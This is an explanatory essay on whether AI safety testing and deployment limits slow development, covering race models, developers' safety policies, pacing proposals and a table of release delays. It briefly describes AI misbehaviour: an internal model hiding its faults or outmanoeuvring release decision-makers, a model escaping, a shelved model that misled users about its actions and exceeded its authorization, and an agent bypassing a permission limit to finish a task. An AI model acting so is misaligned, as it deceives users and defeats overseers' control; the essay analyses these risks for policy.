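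The essay is about the danger of an AI, or a few people who control one, taking over. It describes a company that first gives a new model to its own researchers, who use it to build a stronger one, and only later releases the stronger one to the public. The takeover might happen after that release, but the earlier model will already have influenced what the stronger one tries to do. If the earlier model has the wrong goals, or serves only a handful of people, a safety test just before release may come too late, because the stronger model might by then be able to hide its faults or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. Competition would add pressure to sell the stronger model, and even if the company refused to release it, someone might steal it or it might escape.

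A large gap would also leave outsiders with less idea of what was coming. Governments and the public learn what AI can do mainly by using it, and they can't prepare well for abilities that only one company has seen. Outside researchers would have weaker models to study and work with, and a few people would hold a larger share of the power that the best models give. Giving access to selected partners helps somewhat, but according to the essay, it probably misses most of these benefits.

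The essay goes further for models close to automating AI research, suggesting that companies should release them publicly before using them for that research. Most developers do the reverse and use a model internally as a test before releasing it. The reasoning is that a hidden flaw does more harm in a model building its successor than in one answering customers' questions.

The argument is weakest on misuse. People who want to make weapons or break into computers can use a public model, and the essay accepts that delaying release probably reduces that danger in the short term. It calls the effect over roughly one to five years unclear, since defenders also benefit from access. Its case against delaying Mythos depends on the judgement that models of that strength pose little risk of global catastrophe, so anyone who doubts that judgement has good reason to prefer the delay.

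Releasing a model can also speed up AI development at rival companies. They can use the model in their own research or train cheaper models on its answers, which the essay calls plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release. A company that withholds a model may therefore slow its competitors without slowing itself. That would somewhat slow AI progress across the industry, but it would also increase the leader's advantage and so add to concerns about concentrated power.

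The essay mentions that long delays would be costly, but it doesn't discuss how the lost money would affect development. If lost sales slow work on the next model, a limit on release also slows development, at least a little, and the gap between internal and public models grows by less than the length of the delay suggests. With four months between internal and public use, the public is behind by the progress the developer made in those four months, and a developer that is short of money makes less progress.

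The essay also concedes that a harmful delay could be worthwhile if it made later limits on internal use or development easier to impose. Some rules already in force apply mainly at release. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before publicly deploying a frontier model. A company could comply by spending longer on the report while its researchers kept using the model every day.

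## The views that competition shortens testing and that customers reward it

The arguments so far are about how a given length of testing affects a developer's income. Two other views start from the income. One is that a developer that loses sales while it tests will test for less time, especially when a rival is close. The other is that customers prefer a model that behaves reliably, so a developer that tests properly earns back at least some of what the wait cost.

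If competition does shorten testing, short delays are poor evidence that thorough testing costs little, because developers may be keeping delays short by testing less. The loop of lost sales and late models would also work differently. The calculation assumed a fixed month of testing, but a developer that fell behind could test for less time to catch up.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to examine its new o3 model. GPT-4, released two years earlier, was tested for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter and said testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts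 back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

The comparison may exaggerate the change if six months was OpenAI's whole testing period for GPT-4 and a few days was the time some testers had with o3. Software can also do some of the tests that people used to do by hand, and finish them in hours. But greater efficiency wouldn't explain why people involved in the testing found it less thorough.

Outside testers made a similar complaint in July 2026. Some said they now had days with a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use, so they couldn't finish large tests before release. The tests had also become more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test. To build it responsibly, he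 would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Competition can't fully explain why testing is cut short. Hard tests would be expensive even if a developer had no rivals, and a company short of chips has its own reason to limit how much computing power testers use. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the fact that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Such testers can hardly refuse a short deadline, which makes it easy for a company in a hurry to cut testing. But nobody Axios quoted linked a particular deadline to a company's sales.

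### A promise to pause that depends on the lead

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

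The change fits what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said a month earlier at the World Economic Forum. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and that Amodei said he would prefer that. But Amodei thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". On this reasoning, a company that stops alone gives up its position while its rivals build the dangerous models anyway.

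Critics had already questioned how much such a policy was worth. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in May 2025 when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection, questioned what a commitment means if a company can abandon it without public scrutiny. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to define the fourth level by then, including the warning signs that a model was approaching it, but it hadn't published those signs. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that changes need approval from its board, after consultation with a trust set up to hold the company to account. The article also quoted a safety researcher at a leading developer who had predicted in 2024 that voluntary rules would work only until AI came close to human level, when competitive pressure would take over.

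The February change looks like what that researcher predicted. One can defend it as more honest, since a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do may not be believable. But a company that pauses only when it has a comfortable lead is least likely to pause in a close race, when it has the most reason to hurry. The new wording didn't end pauses altogether, since Anthropic's delay to pre-training came later in 2026.

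### How a race rewards cutting safety

Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of this pressure. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

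A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose there are n teams, none of which knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than haste. If all the teams use the same safety level s and one of them lowers its level by a tiny amount x:

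- Its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains xse/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now has an extra chance x of disaster. This costs it x/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is 1 or more, they choose complete safety.

Now take two firms with e = 1 and µ = 1, and suppose at first that each can either test fully (s = 1) or cut its testing by a fifth (s = 0.8). If only one firm cuts, it wins 68% of the time, and its AI then succeeds 80% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.68 × 0.8, or about 0.54. The careful firm wins the other 32% of the time, and its AI then always succeeds. The table gives the firm's payoff first and its rival's second.

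| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests fully** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.32, 0.54 |
| **Firm cuts testing** | 0.54, 0.32 | 0.40, 0.40 |

Each firm does better by cutting safety, getting 0.54 instead of 0.50 if its rival doesn't cut and 0.40 instead of 0.32 if its rival does. So both cut, and each gets 0.40 instead of the 0.50 it would get if neither cut. If the firms can choose any safety level, each gains by going slightly lower than the other until both reach 0.5, as the formula predicts. The winner's AI then causes a disaster half the time, and each firm's payoff falls to 0.25.

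The result depends heavily on what the loser gets. If e is 0.5 instead of 1, the formula gives s = 1 and neither firm cuts safety. That matters for companies selling AI today, because the one with the second-best model still has customers. But with five firms and e at 1, safety falls to 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that more information can make disaster more likely. In the two-firm case, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each firm learns its own capability, and is also 67% if everyone's capability is public. With public capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes precautions only as far as its lead allows. Anthropic's revised policy follows a similar rule. A later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, finds that openness can raise or lower the risk, because firms that learn about each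 other may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners.

### Budgets, signals and the size of the effect

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes money, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, and each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

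Once more than a certain number of firms are racing to build AGI, they continue even though each expects AGI to hurt it more than help it. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they can do more safety work while developing faster. Losing revenue would therefore slow development in any market, but it might also make developers less careful if there are only a few of them, whereas in a crowded market it would make them safer. The frontier has only a handful of developers, but nobody knows whether that is few enough for lost revenue to make them less careful.

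In both of these models, firms choose only once, but real companies can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that this can make restraint possible. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that ends all profits.

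Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe pace, their profits grow faster by 0.5, which is half of 2 − 1. Racing together is worth it only if the risk of disaster, measured as a rate in the same units, is below 0.5. If the rival races anyway, a leader that keeps to the safe pace gives up growth of 1, half of 2. So if the risk is between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off slowing down together, but each does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so they may still race. Above 1, racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

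Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm whose progress stays hidden until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. A long period of private testing could therefore undermine a shared slowdown unless the developer tells rivals or outside evaluators what it has built.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how racing affects the chance of catastrophe in the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three developers racing, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a rule that binds all three and maximises their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals cut the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 35%, and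 the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. This reduction is 27% of the one achieved under the common rule.

These figures describe a scenario. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose how strongly the prize depends on speed so that developers would put half their compute into research. The calculation therefore can't show that competition makes real companies move fast. He also holds safety work at 5% of compute and leaves revenue from customers out of the payoffs. When he raises the safety share to 25%, the racing developers put all their remaining compute into research and stop serving customers, which a company that needed sales to pay for its chips couldn't do.

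So the race models support the claim that fear of losing the lead makes developers less careful, but they offer much less evidence about whether lost sales have the same effect. People do seem to react as the models suggest, at least in a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind drove the unsafe moves, even among players who weren't especially willing to take risks. But the game didn't include business customers who might leave after an accident.

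### Whether customers pay for safety

Amodei has argued that safety helps sales. He told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). This is plausible, since a bank that lets a model work on its accounts wants to know what the model will do. Much of the work that makes a model follow instructions or report its actions honestly also makes it a better product.

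Rushing a release can also hurt the developer. In April 2025, the month of the Financial Times report, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began agreeing with almost anything users told it. Obsolete reported that an OpenAI employee had just boasted that this was the company's fastest update to that model yet. OpenAI withdrew the update days later.

A larger case followed in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. The model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it did what people wanted, and it misled users about its own actions more often, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). OpenAI had already paid to train a model it then couldn't sell. Earlier safety work might have saved some of that money, though OpenAI stopped the release because of its own tests, not customer complaints.

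Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a difficulty for the view that customers reward safety, which is that a developer has to balance "staying within scope" against "avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle. Suppose an engineer asks a model to update a set of records, and it lacks permission to open one of them. Stopping to ask is safer but takes the engineer's time, while finding another way in finishes the job but may do damage that nobody notices for weeks. Customers may well prefer the persistent model until something goes wrong, so a developer that makes its model more cautious could lose sales.

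Direct evidence on what buyers pay for is hard to find, and Amodei was describing the appeal of his own product. Business customers pay more for Claude than for open models, which shows that price isn't their only concern, but they may be paying for better code rather than safety. The slowdown in Anthropic's third quarter suggests that performance matters a great deal, if thezvi is right about its cause.

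If customers reward testing, they probably reward checks for everyday reliability much more than checks for rare catastrophes. A bank benefits from a model that doesn't delete its records, but it gains almost nothing from tests of whether a stranger could use the same model to make a biological weapon, and it may find the resulting filters a nuisance. Developers get little market reward for guarding against the worst accidents, because a careful developer and its customers would suffer along with everyone else. Buyers also can't easily tell how well a model has been tested before they use it.

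### What would tell the views apart

A fall in testing time across the whole industry would be weak evidence that competition shortens testing, since automated tests could also explain it. A comparison of two developers over the same months, one of which has just lost the lead to the other, would be more useful. If competition shortens testing, the developer that has fallen behind should give testers less time and less access for its next model than the leader does. If customers reward testing, businesses should stay longer with the model that has the better record among those of similar ability and price, and good results from outside testers should bring in orders before any rival has an accident.

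Both predictions could be right, in which case developers would keep the tests whose results customers notice and cut the others. The strongest evidence against the competition view would be a developer that fell behind, chose to test its next model for longer, and kept its customers. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is partial evidence against that view, because the company gave up a launch while it had strong rivals. But it made that decision after months of reports of AI models breaking into other organisations' systems, and it had just paused training of its most capable models, so it had reasons to hold back that had little to do with customer demand.

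## The view that slower development is worth its cost

Some people accept that testing and deployment limits slow development and would like to slow it further. They think safety researchers can use the extra months to make later models less dangerous, and that this is worth the lost sales. Their case depends on how much a month of delay improves safety, and on whether a developer can still pay for its chips while it waits.

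In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He isn't asking them to stop training. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if developers use the time to improve alignment, which means making models pursue the goals their developers intend.

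Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Developers in democratic countries would then agree to limit the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The second and third steps would also bind rivals, so each developer would keep most of the sales it would lose by waiting alone.

Dario Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), who publishes as thezvi, it proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to develop more capable ones.

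This promise restricts research, not sales, so Anthropic could sell the model during the two weeks and lose no revenue. It also slows research very little. If the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one, two weeks of work with the old model would delay the next model by only 2.3 days. If the new model doubles the pace of research, the delay is a week. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate and compared it to a driver near a cliff in thick fog slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

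### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes four rules that the US government could impose on American developers. The numbers in the table are the group's examples.

| Rule | Example | Likely effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving models | All compute serves outside customers | More capacity to sell, but only existing models |
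| Minimum compute shares | 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety research | More capacity to sell, and slow improvement |
| Lag on models used for research | Developers may use only models trained at least nine months ago | New models can go on sale at once |
| Monthly risk cap | Less than 1% existential risk per company | Depends on what independent assessors find |

Unlike most of the limits described so far, the first two rules move compute from research to customers. The group intended this so that companies could keep earning revenue while they slowed down. Anthropic spent at most about a third of its compute budget on serving paying and free users in the first half of 2026, so a 70% minimum would roughly double the compute it uses for them.

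Revenue probably wouldn't double, though. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, is just above one, so a 10% price cut raises use by only slightly more than 10%. To sell twice as much, developers would have to cut prices nearly in half, and their revenue would hardly change. Anthropic has more customers at present prices than it can serve, so it would gain some revenue at first, but it would also be selling older models.

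The AI Futures Project expects a fixed research share to add most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, when time is worth less. The lag on research models instead slows progress most when AI is advancing fastest. The lag also lets the public use new models before the developer's own researchers do, as *Beware delaying public deployment* recommended.

The group thinks a risk cap would work best if assessors could apply it competently. A developer could then meet the cap by spending money instead of time, for example by monitoring its models more closely or choosing a safer but less efficient design. But the assessors would have to estimate a danger that nobody can measure directly, and companies would press them for low estimates.

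### Learning first, then repeating the original path

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to work out what such rules would cost. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay.

Like his model of racing developers, his scenario runs from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and its compute doubles every six months. No stage of development may come more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped.

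A month of safety research at the usual 5% share produces knowledge that removes 8.3% of the risk from all later models. Without that knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times to meet the cap.

Giving them all the compute would increase their share twentyfold, but Gan assumes they would then learn only 2.7 times as fast. Each halving would take 2.9 months, and all the halvings together would take at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months in total, but the developer needs some of that time and compute to build the models.

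Gan's solution is for the developer to do safety research first and then follow its original development plan. Suppose it has 100 chips and would normally use 50 for capability research. It instead spends a year using every chip for safety research. By then it has 400 chips, so the 50 it needs to begin capability research are one eighth of the total instead of half. Six months later, the original plan calls for 100 chips for capability research, and the developer has 800. The share it needs stays at one eighth, and every stage comes exactly 12 months late.

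If all the spare chips also go to safety research, the chance of catastrophe (people irreversibly losing control of AI) falls to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 8% figure is based on safety research being only 69% as productive as the scenario normally assumes. At the normal level, the chance is 2%.

In the scenario, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from the service over five years. They lose all of the value from the first two years, because the developer doesn't serve them until month 30. The five-year loss is only 13% because compute and model quality grow so fast that most of the value comes near the end.

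In a version of the slowdown with smaller losses, development begins after 7.5 months. The developer then gives 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety research and 39% to customers. Customers lose 4.1% of the value over five years and about half of the value over two years. The chance of catastrophe is again 8%, but this time only if safety research is as productive as the scenario normally assumes.

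As in the race model, these inputs are judgments, not estimates from data, and Gan chose the compute shares himself. Other forecasters put the danger much lower, and he cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The most important number in the model is how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, and nobody has measured it. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the model assumes, no rule can keep both promises. If it achieved nothing, minimum compute shares that added a year to development would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would live longer with each dangerous model.

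So the calculation supports slowing down only if researchers use the time well. It also assumes that what they learn from early models still applies to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge doesn't carry over, slowing down to learn first is justified only if safety research is more productive than the scenario assumes.

### Whether customers or research should give up compute

Gan's companion paper on allocating compute uses the same scenario to compare two sources of extra safety compute. A developer that takes it from customers can release every model on time, but customers get less service in the meantime. If the developer takes it from capability research instead, customers keep their share, but later models arrive late. Each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the 18-month period by 0.11 months, or about three days.

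Slower development also gives safety researchers more time before each new model. In Gan's main example, taking a point of compute from capability research therefore reduces risk by 25% more than taking it from customers. Whether this justifies the delay depends on what happens to the research chips when development is finished.

If all those chips can serve customers immediately, the customers' share rises to 95%. Delay postpones that increase, so taking the safety compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from research. If none of the chips can serve customers, perhaps because the developer built them into systems designed for training, the share is only 45%. Customers then lose much less from delay, and research should give up compute too. The loss is the same from either source when the customers' share after completion is 63.5%.

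Some chips should also come from capability research when the regulator wants a lot of extra safety work, because taking the first few from customers does little harm but each further chip hurts them more. If capability research already uses more than 64% of compute, Gan finds that some chips should come from it regardless of what customers could do with them afterwards. The estimate for Anthropic is 73%, though its true research share could be lower.

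If the developer spends a constant 14.8% of its compute on safety, all of it taken from customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. If it does more of the safety work early, the chance falls to 51% for the same total loss of service, equal to about two months of normal service. Customers lose less when the developer takes compute from them early, because it has fewer chips and weaker models then. Neither schedule delays any model, so a good part of the safety gain in this scenario requires no slowdown.

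Taking compute from customers may not cost the developer much money either. In the constant version, customers get 22% less compute than before. If demand responds to price as in the estimates above, developers could charge more for the remaining service and earn almost the same revenue. A developer acting alone would probably lose customers to cheaper rivals, so this works only if its rivals follow the same rule. Gan measures the value of service to customers, not revenue, and his model contains no prices.

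### If lost sales slow the growth of compute

Both papers fix the growth of compute in advance, so a developer that serves nobody for 30 months still doubles its chips every six months, however it pays for them. This leaves out the effect of lost sales on compute, which people worried about lost sales care about most. Gan lists the assumption among the limits of his analysis and defends it partly by pointing out that developers buy compute long before they use it.

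That is a fair defence of a short delay. But Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and the version of the plan that includes a year of learning takes 30 months. The developer would have to order the chips for at least the last year of the plan after it had stopped earning money.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its accounts. If its compute spending doubles every six months, it will spend another $125 billion in the following 18 months, nearly all of the $131 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June. The full 30 months would cost about $555 billion. Falling chip prices would reduce that total, which doesn't include staff costs. Investors might fund such a plan, but they would have to wait two and a half years for the company's next sale.

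Suppose instead that lost revenue slows the growth of compute, so that it doubles every nine months instead of every six. The next calculation applies Gan's method to that case, which he doesn't consider. The developer still wants to repeat its original path, so it needs as many research chips at each stage as before. But it has fewer chips in total, and research takes up a growing share of them. After u months of development, the share is

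½ × 2^(u/6 − (12+u)/9).

The table assumes that the developer had 100 chips when the year of learning began.

| Months of development | Research chips needed | Total chips, doubling every 6 months | Research share | Total chips, doubling every 9 months | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 400 | 12.5% | 252 | 19.8% |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 12.5% | 400 | 25.0% |
| 12 | 200 | 1,600 | 12.5% | 635 | 31.5% |
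| 18 | 400 | 3,200 | 12.5% | 1,008 | 39.7% |

Research now needs about 20% of compute at the start and 40% at the end, instead of a steady 12.5%. If existing contracts protect compute growth during the year of learning, so that growth slows only afterwards, the share rises from 12.5% to 25%.

Slower growth only slightly weakens the most cautious version of the plan. The plan then keeps the risk below the cap only if safety research is at least about 73% as productive as assumed, up from 69%. The rise is small because, in Gan's model, how much researchers learn depends on their share of compute, not the number of chips they have. If the number of chips matters too, slower growth would do more harm.

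The cheaper version does much worse. Its developer still needs about 40% of compute for safety, while the share for capability research rises from 28% to 56%. That leaves 32% for customers at the start of development and less than 4% at the end, when fewer chips would serve them than before the plan began. Sales would then fall again, leaving the developer even less money for compute. To avoid this, it would have to finish later than planned or find other funding.

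The estimated delay from an ordinary pause also depends on this assumption. In Gan's scenario, a developer that stops capability research for the first 12 months finishes only 5.2 months late, because it resumes with four times as many chips. If its compute doubles every nine months instead, it finishes 8.8 months late. The extra 3.6 months come from slower compute growth, which Gan's calculation leaves out. The developer might avoid much of this extra delay if all its chips served customers during the pause, since it would still have plenty to sell.

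### Rivals, idle chips and lost benefits

Critics object that a slowdown in the United States would let China take the lead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he supports restrictions on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft.

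The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the American industry halted. Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods that an American slowdown would slow them too. The group also says American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so racing ahead might simply give China a stronger model to steal.

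These replies make a reasonable case for a delay of up to a year, but they don't support the second year in Amodei's "year or two" unless China slows down as well. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that even two years would be too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement, and he wants developers to pause AI research while governments negotiate one. Developers would find such a pause much harder to pay for than the 12 months in Gan's scenario.

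Another objection is that a slowdown wastes skilled people and expensive chips. Chips needn't stand idle under the AI Futures Project's rules, because developers can use them for customers or safety research. Staff are harder to move, because an engineer who is good at training larger models may not be much use in safety research. Gan's model doesn't include staff. His assumption that twenty times the compute share produces only 2.7 times the learning may allow for some of this difficulty, but he didn't base it on how fast people can change fields.

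Unused chips can also make the end of a pause more dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that if companies stockpile them under an international agreement, development could become extremely fast once the agreement ends. Gan's hypothetical developer avoids this by returning to its original pace, but a real company with four times the chips and impatient investors might not.

One objection to slower development is that it delays help for people who would have benefited from AI sooner. Amodei, who argues for slowing down, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A cure delayed by a year would come too late for some patients. Supporters of slower development reply that a catastrophe would destroy the benefits for everyone.

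Which consideration matters more depends mainly on how large the danger is. Suppose that AI, once finished, brings the same benefit every year, and that a catastrophe would eliminate all of it. If a year's delay cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, the delay is worthwhile if the benefits would last more than about 16 months. If it cuts the chance from 5% to 2.5%, they would have to last more than 39 years. Someone who accepts the lower figures and cares mostly about people alive today could reasonably oppose the delay, even if they agreed that it would make AI safer.

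### Learning about the risks before adopting widely

Economists have studied the related question of how fast a society should adopt a technology when it doesn't yet know how harmful the technology is. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), find that adoption should be gradual if society learns about the risks over time. Joshua Gans (2025) finds that learning about the harms by using the technology generally favours faster adoption. Both summaries are from Gan.

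The value of delaying a release depends partly on whether testing or use would reveal a model's faults. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth 10 a year but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would do 200 worth of damage. Releasing it to everyone for a year would bring 10 in benefits and an average of 20 in damage, so releasing it to everyone immediately would be a mistake. If testers can find out within a year whether the fault exists, it is better to wait. But if the fault appears only when people use the model, waiting would not reveal it. Releasing the model to a tenth of customers would then be better, if that could reveal the fault with a tenth of the damage. The average net loss in the first year would be 1, and the developer would then know whether it could safely sell the model to everyone.

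A developer may need to learn from both testing and release. Testers can check in advance whether a model helps people make weapons, but some faults appear only after many customers have used the model for ordinary work. A restricted release reveals some of those faults and brings in some revenue, so it can be better than delaying release completely. It works less well for the catastrophe in Gan's scenario, where even a small release or use inside the company might be enough for people to lose control.

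## How much time testing and safety pauses have added

People on both sides of the main dispute can accept that safety work sometimes delays a release. They disagree about whether the next model also has to wait for that work, which would slow development regardless of what happens to sales.

In 2026, developers' own decisions delayed releases and training runs by 11 days to about seven weeks. Most of the known delays came from securing the systems in which models train and from repairs after accidents. Fewer came from testing finished models to decide whether to sell them. At least one large training run started late, which probably had some effect on later models, but the public evidence doesn't show how late any of those models were.

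### Pauses and delays from 2019 to 2026

In each case below, the developer made the decision itself. The cases don't include government orders, such as the one that took Claude Fable 5 off the market.

| When | What the developer held up | For how long | Main reason | Was a later model delayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI: full version of GPT-2 | 9 months | Fear of misuse | Probably not |
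| 2022–23 | OpenAI: GPT-4, after its main training | About 7 months | Testing and further training | Unclear |
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI: a downloadable model | Under a month | Extra safety tests | Probably not |
| By July 2026 | OpenAI: staff use of a long-running model | Not stated | Unwanted behaviour in use | Unclear |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI: RL on models meant for release | 2 weeks | Repairs after an incident | Yes, GPT-6 Astra |
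| July–August 2026 | OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August, perhaps 5 weeks | Security and checks on behaviour | Probably, a later Astra |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: some Astra work, and its release | Some weeks | Security and protection against misuse | Possibly |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic: some hacking tests and riskier RL tasks | Several weeks for the RL tasks | Repairs after incidents | Unclear |
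| 2026 | Anthropic: pre-training of a new base model | Over a month | Protection against theft | Probably, that model |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: RL and internal use of its best models | 11 days | Repairs after an incident | Possibly, by days |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released; successor 7 weeks later | Poor test results | Unclear |
| 2026 | Meta: Muse | Unknown | Safety and security | Unclear |

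Several of these periods overlap, so adding up the third column would count some weeks two or three times. The Meta case is based on a remark that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made in September 2026.

### Delays caused by tests

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce spam and false news. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November. OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, and the nine-month delay did little visible harm to work on its next model, the much larger GPT-3, which it described in May 2020.

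It is harder to tell how much time testing added to GPT-4's release. OpenAI finished the main training in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023. The company spent about six of those months testing the model, but it also used that time to train it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, so testing alone added less than six months.

In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of an open model for the second time in four weeks. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reported that the company wanted extra safety tests because it couldn't withdraw the model once people had downloaded it. OpenAI released it in early August 2025, two days before GPT-5. The extra tests evidently hadn't stopped the company from finishing GPT-5, a more capable model. But the open model was a side project, and a delay to the flagship might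 have tied up more of the people needed to finish a more capable one.

Testing led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI did so because the model didn't stay within its authorization as well as the company wanted, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

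Customers got their upgrade between 17 and 47 days later than planned, depending on which day in October OpenAI had intended to release it. The delay may overstate what they lost, because GPT-6.2 could be better than GPT-6.1 would have been. Pre-training alone takes weeks or months, so OpenAI probably built GPT-6.2 largely from work it had already done.

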